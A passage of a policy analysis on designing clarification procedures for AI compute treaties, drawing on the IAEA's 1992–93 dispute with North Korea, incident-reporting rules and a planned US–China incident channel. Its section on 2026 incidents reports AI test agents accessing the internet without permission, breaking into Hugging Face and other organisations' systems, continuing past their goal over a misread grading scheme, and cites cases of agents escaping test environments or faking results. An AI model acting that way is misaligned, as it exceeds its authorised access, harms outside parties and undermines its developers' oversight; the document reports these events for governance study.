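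The secretariat can detect deleted files if the operator sends it a hash of every checkpoint and log file as soon as it creates them. The secretariat then has a complete list before any dispute begins and can request files from it at random. If the operator has deleted 1% of the files, 300 random requests have a 95% chance of including at least one missing file. An operator could still leave a file off the list from the start, but the secretariat's own meters would show chips running during hours with no listed files.

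Honest operators also lose files when disks fail or people make mistakes. A second copy on separate equipment would prevent most of these losses, and a duty to report the rest immediately would help distinguish accidents from losses that occur only after a question arrives. If the agreement attached no consequence to a missing file, a guilty state would do better to lose the file than to produce it. The parties could treat the loss of a record the state had a duty to keep as a procedural violation, as Baker and colleagues suggest for a refusal to answer.

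## North Korea's 1992 declaration: who decides that an explanation fails

Even if a state has kept every record, someone has to judge whether its explanation fits them. North Korea's 1992 nuclear declaration led to a well-documented dispute over that judgement. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency found the mismatch, and what began as a technical question reached the UN Security Council.

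Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire any and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check their nuclear material. Each state signs a separate agreement with the IAEA on these checks, known as safeguards. North Korea joined the treaty in December 1985, but its safeguards agreement took effect only on 10 April 1992. It submitted the required list of its nuclear material on 4 May, almost four weeks before the 30 May deadline.

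### Two gloves that did not match

The list included a small quantity of plutonium, which can be used as the explosive in a nuclear bomb. Plutonium forms in a reactor's uranium fuel, and a reprocessing plant separates it chemically, leaving radioactive waste. North Korea said it had run its unfinished plant, the Radiochemical Laboratory, only once, in 1990, on damaged fuel rods from a small reactor.

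Inspectors took samples of both the plutonium and the waste. The mix of isotopes (lighter and heavier atoms of the same element) depends on how long the fuel spent in the reactor, so plutonium and waste from the same batch should match, but these did not. Hans Blix, the IAEA's Director General, compared them to two gloves from different pairs when he briefed the Security Council in April 1993 (IAEA, 1993). The mismatch suggested that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, which would match the waste, and waste it had not shown the inspectors, which would match the plutonium. The analysis also suggested several rounds of reprocessing, but it could not show whether the undeclared plutonium amounted to grams or kilograms.

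Most of the dates below come from the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), which also reproduces the letters between the two sides.

| Date | Step | Days since the declaration | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 May 1992 | North Korea declares its nuclear material | 0 | – |
| July 1992 | Inspectors' results begin to contradict the declaration | 58–88 | 58–88 |
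| 14 September 1992 | IAEA officials see part of a suspect building | 133 | 45–75 |
| 30 November 1992 | Blix sets out the concerns to North Korea's atomic energy minister | 210 | 77 |
| 9 February 1993 | Blix requests a special inspection | 281 | 71 |
| 25 February 1993 | Board of Governors calls for access "without delay" | 297 | 16 |
| 12 March 1993 | North Korea announces its withdrawal from the treaty | 312 | 15 |
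| 1 April 1993 | Board finds non-compliance | 332 | 20 |
| 11 May 1993 | Security Council adopts Resolution 825 | 372 | 40 |

More than six months passed between the first contradictory results and the request for a special inspection, and no deadline applied. After Blix made the request, the Board took only 51 days to reach its finding.

The IAEA used the slow months to take more samples, ask for operating records and seek access to two sites at the Nyongbyon research centre. Its officials visited both in September. One was unrelated to nuclear work. At the other, the officials saw only military equipment, and their hosts told them that the building had one storey. Satellite photographs taken during its construction later showed a lower storey, whose design strongly suggested nuclear waste disposal. Photographs from that autumn showed another apparent waste site being covered with earth.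 The road to it had disappeared, and trees and shrubs had been newly planted there.

While the experts were exchanging questions, North Korea was apparently hiding the evidence. The waste would have been hard to remove, because by Blix's estimate each kilogram of plutonium produced about 200 cubic metres of it.

Some of the delay came from Blix's decision to ask first for an informal visit, which he thought North Korea would accept more easily than a special inspection. Special inspections go beyond the IAEA's routine access, and the agency had never used one at an undeclared site. Blix asked for the visit on 30 November, relying on an earlier invitation from the North Korean minister, Choi Hak Gun. The North Koreans did not refuse, but replied that it would not be "normal" to take samples on such a visit. After 40 days without a positive answer, Blix indicated that he would turn to the rules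 on special inspections. He made the formal request after a mission to Pyongyang and almost two weeks of talks with an inspection team.

The Board's resolution of 25 February gave Blix a month to report back but set no date for North Korea, which had only to respond "positively and without delay". The next day Blix proposed that an inspection team leave Vienna on 13 March and arrive in Pyongyang on 16 March. North Korea announced its withdrawal on 12 March. The Board then called a meeting for 31 March. On 19 March Blix gave North Korea the only dated ultimatum in the dispute, warning Choi that without access he would have to report non-compliance at that meeting, 12 days later.

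### Four bodies and four tests

The inspectors had to establish only whether the figures and samples agreed with the declaration, not what North Korea intended or even how much plutonium was missing. Blix told the Security Council that many states make reporting errors, which closer investigation normally clears up, and that North Korea had resolved some of the smaller inconsistencies.

For quantities, inspectors also have an agreed idea of what a normal error looks like. The IAEA's current safeguards glossary defines "material unaccounted for" as:

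Material unaccounted for = (opening stock + additions − removals) − closing stock

A plant that handles plutonium in bulk will almost never get a gap of exactly zero, because its measurements are imperfect. The glossary gives an expected uncertainty of 1% for plutonium reprocessing, so a much larger gap needs an explanation. Unexplained chip-hours are the same kind of quantity, but nobody has agreed on a comparable figure for them, and the honest operator in the earlier example left 30% unexplained.

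Blix had to judge North Korea's explanation under Article 73 of the safeguards agreement, which allows a special inspection if the state's information, including its explanations, "is not adequate for the Agency to fulfil its responsibilities". He had to decide whether North Korea's answers allowed the IAEA to confirm that the declaration was correct and complete, and he concluded that they did not. He could reach this conclusion without deciding whether North Korea was lying. An AI agreement could apply the same test to a state that blames an anomaly on low utilization but has no logs to support this.

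Blix could not send inspectors to the two sites on his own authority, because Article 77 requires the state's agreement for access to additional locations. If the state refuses, the question goes to the Board of Governors, the 35 member states that oversee the IAEA's work. The Board can demand immediate action under Article 18 if it considers the action "essential and urgent" for verification, and it did so on 25 February. The state cannot delay this demand by going to arbitration, where appointing the three arbitrators alone could take 60 days.

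On 1 April the Board applied a different test, from Article 19. It found that the IAEA was "not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of nuclear material to weapons. This wording puts the burden on the state. The Board did not have to show that any plutonium had gone into a bomb, only that North Korea had left the inspectors unable to rule it out. In return, the Board must first give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to provide reassurance.

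The Board also found North Korea in non-compliance for refusing access and information. In his report on 31 March, Blix cited the articles on cooperation and inspections but did not accuse North Korea of possessing undeclared plutonium. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal to answer as this kind of procedural violation. Because the finding rested on the refusal, the Board could reach it without knowing whether grams or kilograms of plutonium were missing.

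The IAEA's Statute then required the Board to report the non-compliance to the UN Security Council, the only one of the four bodies that could impose sanctions. *Resolution 825 (1993)* called on North Korea to reconsider its withdrawal and comply with the safeguards agreement, but set no date and imposed no sanctions. No article set a standard for the Council to apply. Its members had to weigh the finding against the risk of a war in Korea and their own relations with the countries involved, a judgment that no laboratory result could have settled.

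### A finding without access

The technical staff established the mismatch without waiting for a government to accuse North Korea. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state would have had to raise the matter and judge each answer itself. In 1992 that state would probably have been the United States or South Korea, and North Korea could have dismissed the question as coming from an enemy.

North Korea made this objection anyway. It complained that the IAEA had chosen the two sites using "intelligence information" fabricated by the United States. The IAEA said only that the satellite photographs came from a third party. It answered that it had first doubted the declaration because of its own samples, and could not then ignore information about where the missing waste might be. This is a good answer because the samples came first. An AI secretariat that received a tip from an intelligence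 service would be in a much stronger position if its own meters already showed an anomaly at the site.

Because the roles were separate, Blix could also report a technical finding without first winning political agreement. The Board supported him without a vote in February and again in March. A body that decided by consensus and included the accused state, like the Council in MIRI's draft, could not have made the April finding over that state's objection.

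But the finding did not get inspectors into the sites. In September 1993 Choi was still writing to Blix that the nuclear issue was political, according to a United Nations document. North Korea agreed with the United States in October 1994 to freeze its reactor and reprocessing plant under IAEA monitoring, but the dispute over past reprocessing remained unresolved. The IAEA's 2002 *Report by the Director General*, written after North Korea had disabled the monitoring equipment, stated that the agency still could not verify the 1992 declaration.

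That is a poor result for ten years of effort, but the Board's finding does not seem to be the cause. Within 11 months of the declaration, the Board had established that North Korea had not accounted for its plutonium. Other governments then had to decide what they would do to get the sites opened, and they did not do enough. An AI agreement would face the same problem if the accused state ignored a finding. Its parties could reduce the problem by agreeing in advance on what follows a finding, although powerful states may refuse to sign on those terms.

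### Whether the pressure drove North Korea out

Critics of hard deadlines can point out that North Korea announced its withdrawal on 12 March, 15 days after the Board's first resolution and halfway through the month that the Board had given Blix. In its statement, North Korea cited the resolution as a reason and predicted that it would be accused of refusing the inspection, referred to the Security Council and subjected to "collective sanctions". A government that expects to be punished at the end of the month has a reason to leave before then. Choi's letters also support this reading. He maintained that ordinary inspections and consultations could have cleared up the inconsistencies, and he accused the IAEA of having "internationalized" the matter by showing them to other member states.

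Later events partly support the critics. North Korea suspended its withdrawal on 11 June, one day before it would have taken effect. According to the anti-nuclear group WISE International, North Korea maintained that it had left the treaty and had suspended the effect of its withdrawal only to permit talks with the United States. Two Board resolutions and a formal finding had achieved nothing visible before negotiations achieved at least this pause.

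A longer deadline would not have resolved either of North Korea's objections to the visits. In January, weeks before the Board's resolution, it refused them on the grounds that the sites were military and that the IAEA was using a third party's information. It never asked for more time, and it had already had more than six months without a deadline, during which it had apparently buried a waste site. Blix's dated ultimatum came a week after North Korea announced its withdrawal, so the ultimatum cannot have caused the withdrawal.

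The timing is also hard to interpret because North Korea gave a second reason for withdrawing. The United States and South Korea had resumed Team Spirit, a large joint military exercise, and North Korea had declared a "state of semi-war" from 9 March. The Board's resolution probably influenced when North Korea announced its withdrawal, but there is little evidence that a more patient Board would have seen the two sites. We can't tell from one case how much each cause contributed.

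In an AI agreement, what happens when a deadline expires probably matters more than how long the deadline is. North Korea faced the prospect of sanctions at the end of the process. A state has much less reason to leave if a missed deadline leads first to another technical step, such as a rerun of part of the declared training, and if the secretariat keeps the matter confidential until then. But each additional step also gives a guilty state more time.

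The agreement must also cover the period after a state announces that it is leaving. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, and Blix insisted that the safeguards agreement stayed in force until the notice ran out, but North Korea still refused to receive inspectors. In three months, 10,000 H100-equivalents training at 40% utilization would do about 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, some 30 times the limit in the draft AI treaties. Meters, preservation orders and any interim hold would therefore have to remain binding during the notice period. If the state ignored them, the other parties would at least know at once.

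### Setting a deadline from conversion time

To decide how quickly it needs to notice that nuclear material has gone missing, the IAEA starts from the conversion time, which is the time a state would need to turn the material into the metal components of a nuclear explosive. The definition in the IAEA's glossary assumes that the state already has the necessary facilities, has tested the processes and has built the other parts of the bomb. The conversion time doesn't include transporting the material or assembling the weapon.

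*Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran, 2005) quotes the detection goals that the IAEA derived from these times. The table lists those goals beside the conversion times in the current glossary.

| Starting material | Conversion time | Detection goal quoted by Cochran |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium metal | 7–10 days | 1 month |
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in unirradiated compounds and mixtures | 1–3 weeks | 1 month |
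| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium in irradiated fuel | 1–3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched or natural uranium, thorium | 3–12 months | 1 year |

The goals determine how often inspectors visit, and they apply to a "significant quantity", roughly the amount of material from which a state might be able to make one bomb, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. The current glossary still uses conversion time to set how quickly the IAEA must detect a diversion under its standard criteria, but it also describes approaches designed for each state, with their own time targets for detection.

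Cochran thinks 7 to 10 days is realistic for metal, because he estimates that Los Alamos made the last uranium components of the Hiroshima bomb in nine days or less. He finds the one-month goal puzzling, since a state could finish its components weeks before the IAEA was due to detect anything. He also argues that even a month is too short for diplomacy to stop the work, or for the IAEA's staff to report to the Board and the Board to report to the Security Council.

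The North Korean dates support him on the second point. The Security Council adopted its resolution 91 days after Blix requested the special inspection. That is at least nine times as long as North Korea would have needed to turn 8 kilograms of plutonium metal into bomb components, given the preparations that the glossary assumes. The IAEA derived its detection goals from conversion time, but the safeguards agreement set no time limit for explaining a mismatch after inspectors found it.

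The principle could apply fairly directly to AI. The training limit would replace the significant quantity, and the conversion time would be the time a given cluster needs to reach that limit. In the earlier calculation, this ranged from 29 days for 1,000 H100-equivalents to seven hours for 100,000. An agreement could set different deadlines for different clusters, much as the IAEA treats plutonium metal differently from natural uranium. Chips with slow connections between them would resemble the less dangerous materials.

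If the parties also copied the IAEA's cautious assumptions, they would have to assume that the operator has its code and data ready and uses the fastest practical arithmetic. For 10,000 chips, they would then use the 35-hour figure for 8-bit training instead of 2.9 days.

Conversion times for metal have stayed valid for decades, but training times keep shrinking, so the agreement should contain the formula for the deadlines and have the secretariat recalculate them regularly. The time limit would also have to cover the reply, the judgment and the hold as well as detection.

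The parties could relax the deadlines for states with a good record. The IAEA allowed longer detection goals where it had concluded that a state had no undeclared nuclear material or activities. The parties would also need to fund the timetable they chose. Cochran notes that tight budgets and resistance from member states kept IAEA inspections less frequent than the agency's own goals required.

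## The AI incidents of 2026: how long explanations took

A deadline calculated from training times is useful only if the operator can find the answer before it expires. Nobody has yet had to explain a compute anomaly under a treaty, but in 2026 the American developers OpenAI and Anthropic had to explain what their AI agents, models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves, had done to other people's computers without authorisation. These incidents were not compute anomalies, since there was no declaration for a reading to contradict, but they provide some evidence of how quickly a developer can reconstruct events on its own machines.

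### Nine days to identify the source

From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data. Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first. On Thursday 16 July, it announced in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had detected an intrusion "earlier this week" and that an autonomous AI agent system was behind it. It had not yet finished checking whether customers' data was affected.

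According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a security alert on 19 July pointed to unusual activity in the company's own network. Staff began stopping the test runs that day, connected the activity to Hugging Face on 20 July, and disclosed OpenAI's role on 21 July, two days after the alert.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, used an OpenAI conference talk to reconstruct how the company made the connection. When OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some stolen credentials, it learned that Hugging Face had already done so. Each company held half of the evidence, and the source of the attack became clear once they shared it.

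Nine days passed between the start of the intrusion and the attribution, most of them before anyone at OpenAI knew there was something to investigate. Once OpenAI was investigating, it found the connection in a day. Hugging Face's public notice of 16 July doesn't seem to have alerted OpenAI, whose agents kept breaking into parts of OpenAI's own network until 19 July. A clarification procedure would help with the delay before an investigation starts, because the operator would learn from a direct question where to look.

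OpenAI could have started earlier. In late May, an internal team saw agents communicating and reaching the internet without permission, but the managers who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded from the company's technical report that OpenAI had missed several warning signs. A government relaying a question to a company could have the same problem if the question reaches the legal department but not the engineer who knows the answer.

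The early July response also destroyed some evidence. Staff rebuilt a server that the agents had overloaded, which unintentionally erased the messages the agents had left on it. OpenAI later published details of events from May, so other records evidently survived. If the server had held the only copy, a preservation order sent on 20 July would have come too late.

### How the explanation changed

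OpenAI (2026) called its 21 July explanation preliminary. It blamed a combination of models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model, and said they had been looking for solutions to the test. A week later, the company added that the "pre-release" model was a research prototype it had never planned to release. It also reported that the models had entered four accounts on other companies' services.

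The full account followed on 26 August. By then OpenAI had established that the prototype was responsible for most of the intrusion and GPT-5.6 Sol for a smaller part. The explanation of the motive had also changed. Many of the agents had found the answer they needed days earlier and carried on because they misunderstood how OpenAI would grade the test.

The first account was therefore right about whose agents they were but incomplete about what they had done and why. An answer about unexplained chip-hours would probably develop the same way. Scheduler logs, if they exist, can show within hours which job used the chips. It may take weeks to settle whether that job was training or inference, and which of its operations count towards a legal limit.

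If a formal question had reached OpenAI on 19 July, the day of the alert, the nuclear test ban's 48-hour deadline would have expired at about the time OpenAI gave its preliminary account, two days later. Under the five-day deadline in the two draft AI treaties, the answer would have contained only that same account. The second answer under the Chemical Weapons Convention, due by day 22 (10 August), could have included the corrections but not the technical report, which appeared on day 38. In 38 days, 10,000 H100-equivalents at 40% utilization perform about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or 13 times the draft treaties' training limit.

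OpenAI acted before it had a full explanation. It began stopping the runs a day before it knew of the connection to Hugging Face. By 28 July it had also deactivated the prototype, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access to it. These steps amount to a hold and a form of preservation, and the company took them without an order from anyone.

These intervals are an imperfect guide to how long explanations would take in a treaty dispute. A victim was asking OpenAI for help and journalists were asking questions, so the company had good reason to hurry. A state with a prohibited run to hide would use all the time it had. On the other hand, OpenAI had to trace many agents across several companies' systems, whereas a question about declared compute would concern a specific site and period.

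### Slower cases

An OpenAI agent also gained access to an Australian government portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, reportedly on 18 June. OpenAI reportedly became aware of the access in August and told the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after the event and at least ten days after learning of it.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into the systems of three organisations during misconfigured tests, in incidents that went back to April. The earliest was at least three months old by then, and Anthropic could still identify it, which suggests that enough records had survived. Logs are commonly stored for shorter periods, and the records might have been lost if that had been the case here.

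The table counts days from the start of each event. A dash means that no firm date is available.

| Incident | Detection | First attribution to the developer | Disclosure of the developer's role | Full account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face (from 11 July) | Within 5 days by Hugging Face; 8 by OpenAI | 9 | 10 | 46 |
| Australian Medicare portal (18 June) | 44–74 by OpenAI | – | 84, to the government | – |
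| Anthropic's earliest incident (April) | – | – | 91–120 | – |

Three incidents are too few for an average, and they exclude any that nobody noticed. They do suggest that the time taken to detect an incident varies much more than the time needed for a first explanation. Hugging Face's own security team was watching its servers and noticed within days. In the Australian case, even the developer didn't know for weeks.

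### Investigators who depended on the developer

OpenAI asked two outside groups to examine the Hugging Face incident: METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control. Their 91-page analysis appeared on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's 37-page report. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked the groups to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July.

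According to METR (2026), three researchers worked at OpenAI's offices for six days in total, without payment from the company. They had planned to stay for two days, but OpenAI invited them back twice because the data they first received were too limited. Their remit did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the later break-in at OpenAI itself or the company's own investigation.

The researchers could therefore check OpenAI's explanation of what the agents did during one week, but not whether OpenAI should have noticed sooner. The evidence on that point comes from OpenAI. Its account is more believable because it includes embarrassing facts, such as the missed signs from May, but outsiders still can't tell whether it is complete, because the company chose the period and held the records.

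Hugging Face provided a better check on part of OpenAI's account. It had its own logs and, as Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July, had already published a technical post-mortem. If OpenAI had described events on Hugging Face's servers wrongly, Hugging Face could have contradicted it. A prohibited training run has no victim with a second set of logs, so the secretariat would need its own meters and network taps to provide that check.

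METR has since called for outside experts to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, run the models involved and analyse the training data, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, escaped from test environments or faked results. Running a model and examining its training data would also do much to resolve a disputed compute declaration. States would resist giving foreigners such access, but six days in the developer's offices with data the developer chose would not convince a rival government.

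### Reporting deadlines in law and codes

Several rules now require developers to report incidents within a fixed time. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which is voluntary but signed by OpenAI and Anthropic, spells out the AI Act's duty to report serious incidents "without undue delay". California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act did not apply to any of these incidents because it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

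| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights | 5 days | Same |
| EU code of practice | Death of a person | 10 days | Same |
| EU code of practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days | Same |
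| California, SB 53 | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days | State Office of Emergency Services |
| California, SB 53 | Such an incident with imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | An appropriate authority, such as the police |
| New York, RAISE Act | Safety incident, defined much as in California | 72 hours | New office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Commission information request under the EU AI Act | A request from the Commission | Set in each request | European Commission |

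The EU code lets developers explain an incident in stages. After the initial report, the developer sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. This schedule fits the Hugging Face dates well. If the intrusion counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the initial report was due by 25 July, when OpenAI had a preliminary account but was still a month away from a full one. If a full explanation had been due on day 5, OpenAI would have had to guess or miss the deadline.

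In Europe the deadlines begin when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement, in California when it discovers the incident, and in New York when it determines that one has occurred. Under these rules, the deadlines would have begun nine days into the Hugging Face incident and more than six weeks after the access to the Australian portal. This is fair to developers, who can't report what they don't know, but it gives more time to those who don't look very hard. A treaty could avoid the problem by starting the response period when the secretariat delivers its question, a date that neither side can dispute.

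A short deadline can also have no effect if an incident falls outside the definition that triggers it. Most categories in California's definition of a critical safety incident involve death, injury or harm on a catastrophic scale. The only one that might cover the Hugging Face intrusion is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. That category excludes behaviour in a test designed to produce it. OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking ability, not to see whether models would escape, so lawyers could dispute whether the exclusion applies. Under a compute agreement, a state could similarly claim that an odd reading was not an anomaly, so no deadline had begun. The agreement would need a measurable trigger, such as a number of unexplained chip-hours.

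The European Commission's information requests of August 2026 are closer to a clarification ladder, because the regulator asks and the developer has to answer. The Commission gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models that month. Article 91 governs formal requests of this kind. The Commission must state the legal basis and purpose of a request, the information it wants and a time limit, but the Act doesn't fix the number of days. A developer that ignores the request or gives incorrect, incomplete or misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

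Letting the questioner set the deadline works when a regulator has authority over a company, but it would work less well between states, because the requesting state could demand an answer overnight and then treat silence as a sign of guilt. The penalty for a misleading answer is easier to adopt between states.

All of these reports go from a company to a public authority. None of the rules requires the developer's home government to tell another state what happened. Australia could learn of the access to its portal from its own systems or from OpenAI, but no treaty entitled it to an explanation from the US government.

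### The US–China incident channel

The United States and China have agreed to create a channel that might eventually fill part of this gap. In 2024 an American delegation met Chinese officials in Switzerland to discuss the dangers of AI, but the meeting went badly. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese side treated the concern about runaway AI as theoretical and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser at the time of the meeting, told the newspaper that China sees American proposals for limits as "a trap". Interest revived in May 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments.

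The United States and China held their first formal AI dialogue in September, as part of their trade consultations (Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) carries the Chinese Commerce Ministry's announcement). After a summit in Washington later that month, both governments published short statements, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and to "establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the Chinese text uses "AI". This difference would matter for a treaty that limits training, because both sides would need to agree on what they are limiting.

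The statements leave out nearly everything a clarification procedure needs. The Greek outlet InfoCom pointed out that the White House had not said when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share. Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a Chinese state-media account, wrote that the next talks should settle which incidents the two sides must report, how soon, what they must share and what happens if one of them fails to report. Its author had spoken to people involved in the Chinese negotiations, so the list probably reflects some official thinking. A channel with rules on all four points would resemble the reporting rules in the table.

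Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* disagreed about what would trigger use of the channel. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, suggested an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected a higher threshold, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. The Hugging Face intrusion would have met Triolo's threshold if the victim had been Chinese, but probably not Chan's.

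Triolo also argued that each government must first require its own companies to report serious incidents, because it can't pass on a warning it has not received. The two American state laws would help only indirectly, since their reports go to offices in California and New York, not to the federal officials who would use the channel. No reporting law would have let the federal government warn anyone about the Hugging Face intrusion before 20 July, because OpenAI itself did not make the connection until then.

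A Chinese company in Hugging Face's position would have known by 16 July that an AI system had attacked it, but not whose system it was. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who wrote that it is unclear how either government would assure the other in such a case that "a deliberate attack was not underway". The state under attack would need a way to ask the other government and get an answer, but the two governments have so far described only a way to send warnings.

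### What the November talks added

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue. On 10 November he described the channel as a direct line for either country to promptly warn the other of serious AI incidents, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He also expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Neither government has publicly mentioned a deadline more specific than "promptly".

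Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to The Straits Times (*Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). If both governments keep to this agreement, it will meaningfully restrain how they use AI in war, but it has little bearing on training or incidents.

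The status of the US-China agreement on military AI is also uncertain. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes it. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, on the Czech site volny.centrum.cz, reports that the Chinese foreign ministry's summary mentions keeping AI under human control but no specific limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If China were accused of breaking the agreement, the two sides would first have to argue about what they had agreed to.

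As of 26 November 2026, neither government appears to have published a list of triggers, a deadline for replies or the name of anyone who would judge an explanation. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the next round of the AI dialogue would take place on 27 November, again as part of the trade talks.

That framework makes the channel vulnerable to trade disputes. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that the US-China trade truce expires on 10 January 2027, and that Washington has just announced a plan for a 20% tariff on Chinese goods. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami. If the truce collapsed, the officials responsible for the AI channel would also be fighting over tariffs. Triolo thinks an incident channel could remain useful in tense periods, depending on how well it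 protects sensitive information. It would have a better chance with its own technical staff, who could keep answering each other's questions if the trade negotiators stopped talking.

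## A procedure for AI compute assembled from the cases

A clarification procedure for AI compute can draw on all six cases, because each has a rule or an experience that the others lack. The table compares the cases on the points the procedure must specify.

| Case | First reply | Duty to preserve evidence | Interim hold | Who judges the explanation | Vote needed | What follows silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
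| Chemical Weapons Convention | 10 days | None | None | Requesting state; Council after a challenge inspection | 31 of 41 to stop an inspection | Requesting state may go to the Council or request an inspection |
| Two draft AI treaties | 5 days, with acknowledgement in 36 hours | None during a dispute | Pause of reported runs; power-off where monitoring gives too little assurance | Council | 8 of 15 for an inspection (book); consensus of the US and China (MIRI) | Same |
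| Nuclear test ban | 48 hours | None | None | Member states | 30 of 51 to start an inspection | Council still votes within 96 hours of an inspection request |
| Cybercrime convention | No fixed time | Yes, at least 60 days for another state | None | National authorities and courts | None | No fixed consequence |
| North Korea, 1992–93 | No fixed time | None at the suspect sites | None | IAEA's Director General, then its Board | Majority of the Board | Finding of non-compliance, report to the Security Council |
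| AI incidents of 2026 | 2 to 15 days under the EU code | Voluntary | Voluntary | Regulator within the EU; nobody between states | None | Possible fine for ignoring a Commission request |

In every case someone has to answer a question, but no rule sets a deadline for deciding whether the answer is good enough. The test ban comes closest, since its Council has 96 hours to vote on an inspection, but the Council need not rule on the explanation itself. In practice, this decision can take longer than the answer did. American officials needed 80 days to give their verdict on the 1997 tremor, and the IAEA took more than six months to get from contradictory samples to a formal request for access.

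The cases differ most in what happens before an answer arrives. Only the cybercrime convention requires anyone to preserve evidence immediately, and only the draft AI treaties let an outside body stop the suspected activity. OpenAI took some steps of both kinds in July 2026 without being ordered to. The consequences of silence also differ. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, it only lets the requesting state take the next step, whereas the IAEA's Board found North Korea in non-compliance because it had refused access and information.

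Recent proposals cover stopping and inspecting chips more fully than judging explanations. Of the eight schemes that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, six include challenge inspections and four include switches for disabling chips. They treat dispute resolution as a separate part of an agreement and do not analyze it. They also excluded proposals that discuss only institutions, so their sample underrepresents that work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would use hardware limits, chip tracking and legal controls to halt training above a set size. It compares some of these controls to payroll taxes, which employers withhold before paying wages, and others to the collection of back taxes after an underpayment is discovered. An interim hold falls between the two because it applies after a run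 has started but before anyone has established a violation.

### An illustrative procedure

The procedure below is an illustration, and no government or institute has proposed it in this form. Its deadlines run from the moment the secretariat delivers its question to the requested state's contact point.

| Deadline | Step | Reason from the cases |
|---|---|---|
| At once | The question doubles as an order to preserve checkpoints, logs and network records | The cybercrime convention separates keeping data from disclosing them |
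| 24 hours | The requested state acknowledges the question and sends raw monitoring data | Instruments located the 1997 tremor within about an hour, while Russia's explanation took 12 days |
| 24 hours | The secretariat orders an interim hold if the run could cross the limit before a judgment | OpenAI began stopping its test runs a day before it knew of the link to Hugging Face |
| 72 hours | The requested state sends a technical explanation and shows how its data support it | The test ban allows 72 hours for an explanation once a state requests an inspection |
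| 5 days | Experts find the explanation adequate or inadequate | IAEA staff established the plutonium mismatch without having to prove a weapons programme |
| 48 hours after the finding | The Council decides on the hold and any further measures | The test ban's Council has a fixed time to vote |
| Any time | A state or the secretariat can request an inspection | The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a state skip the questions |

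The secretariat could start the procedure itself, which the Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow its own secretariat to do. The reason for the difference is that the AI secretariat reads the meters, and many anomalies will turn out to be its own mistakes. Scher and Thiergart describe a monitor that compares chip activity with approved patterns. When the activity matches none of them, inspectors review the code to find out whether the operator broke the treaty or the monitor needs an update. New types of workload with their own patterns generally require an update. It would make little sense to put such a question to a council of governments before the technical staff have looked at it.

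The first 24 hours ask for data without an explanation, because a government can forward logs before anyone understands them. The same data tell the secretariat whether it needs a hold, using this test:

Hold if FLOP so far + (chips × peak speed × utilization × seconds until the Council decides) > training limit

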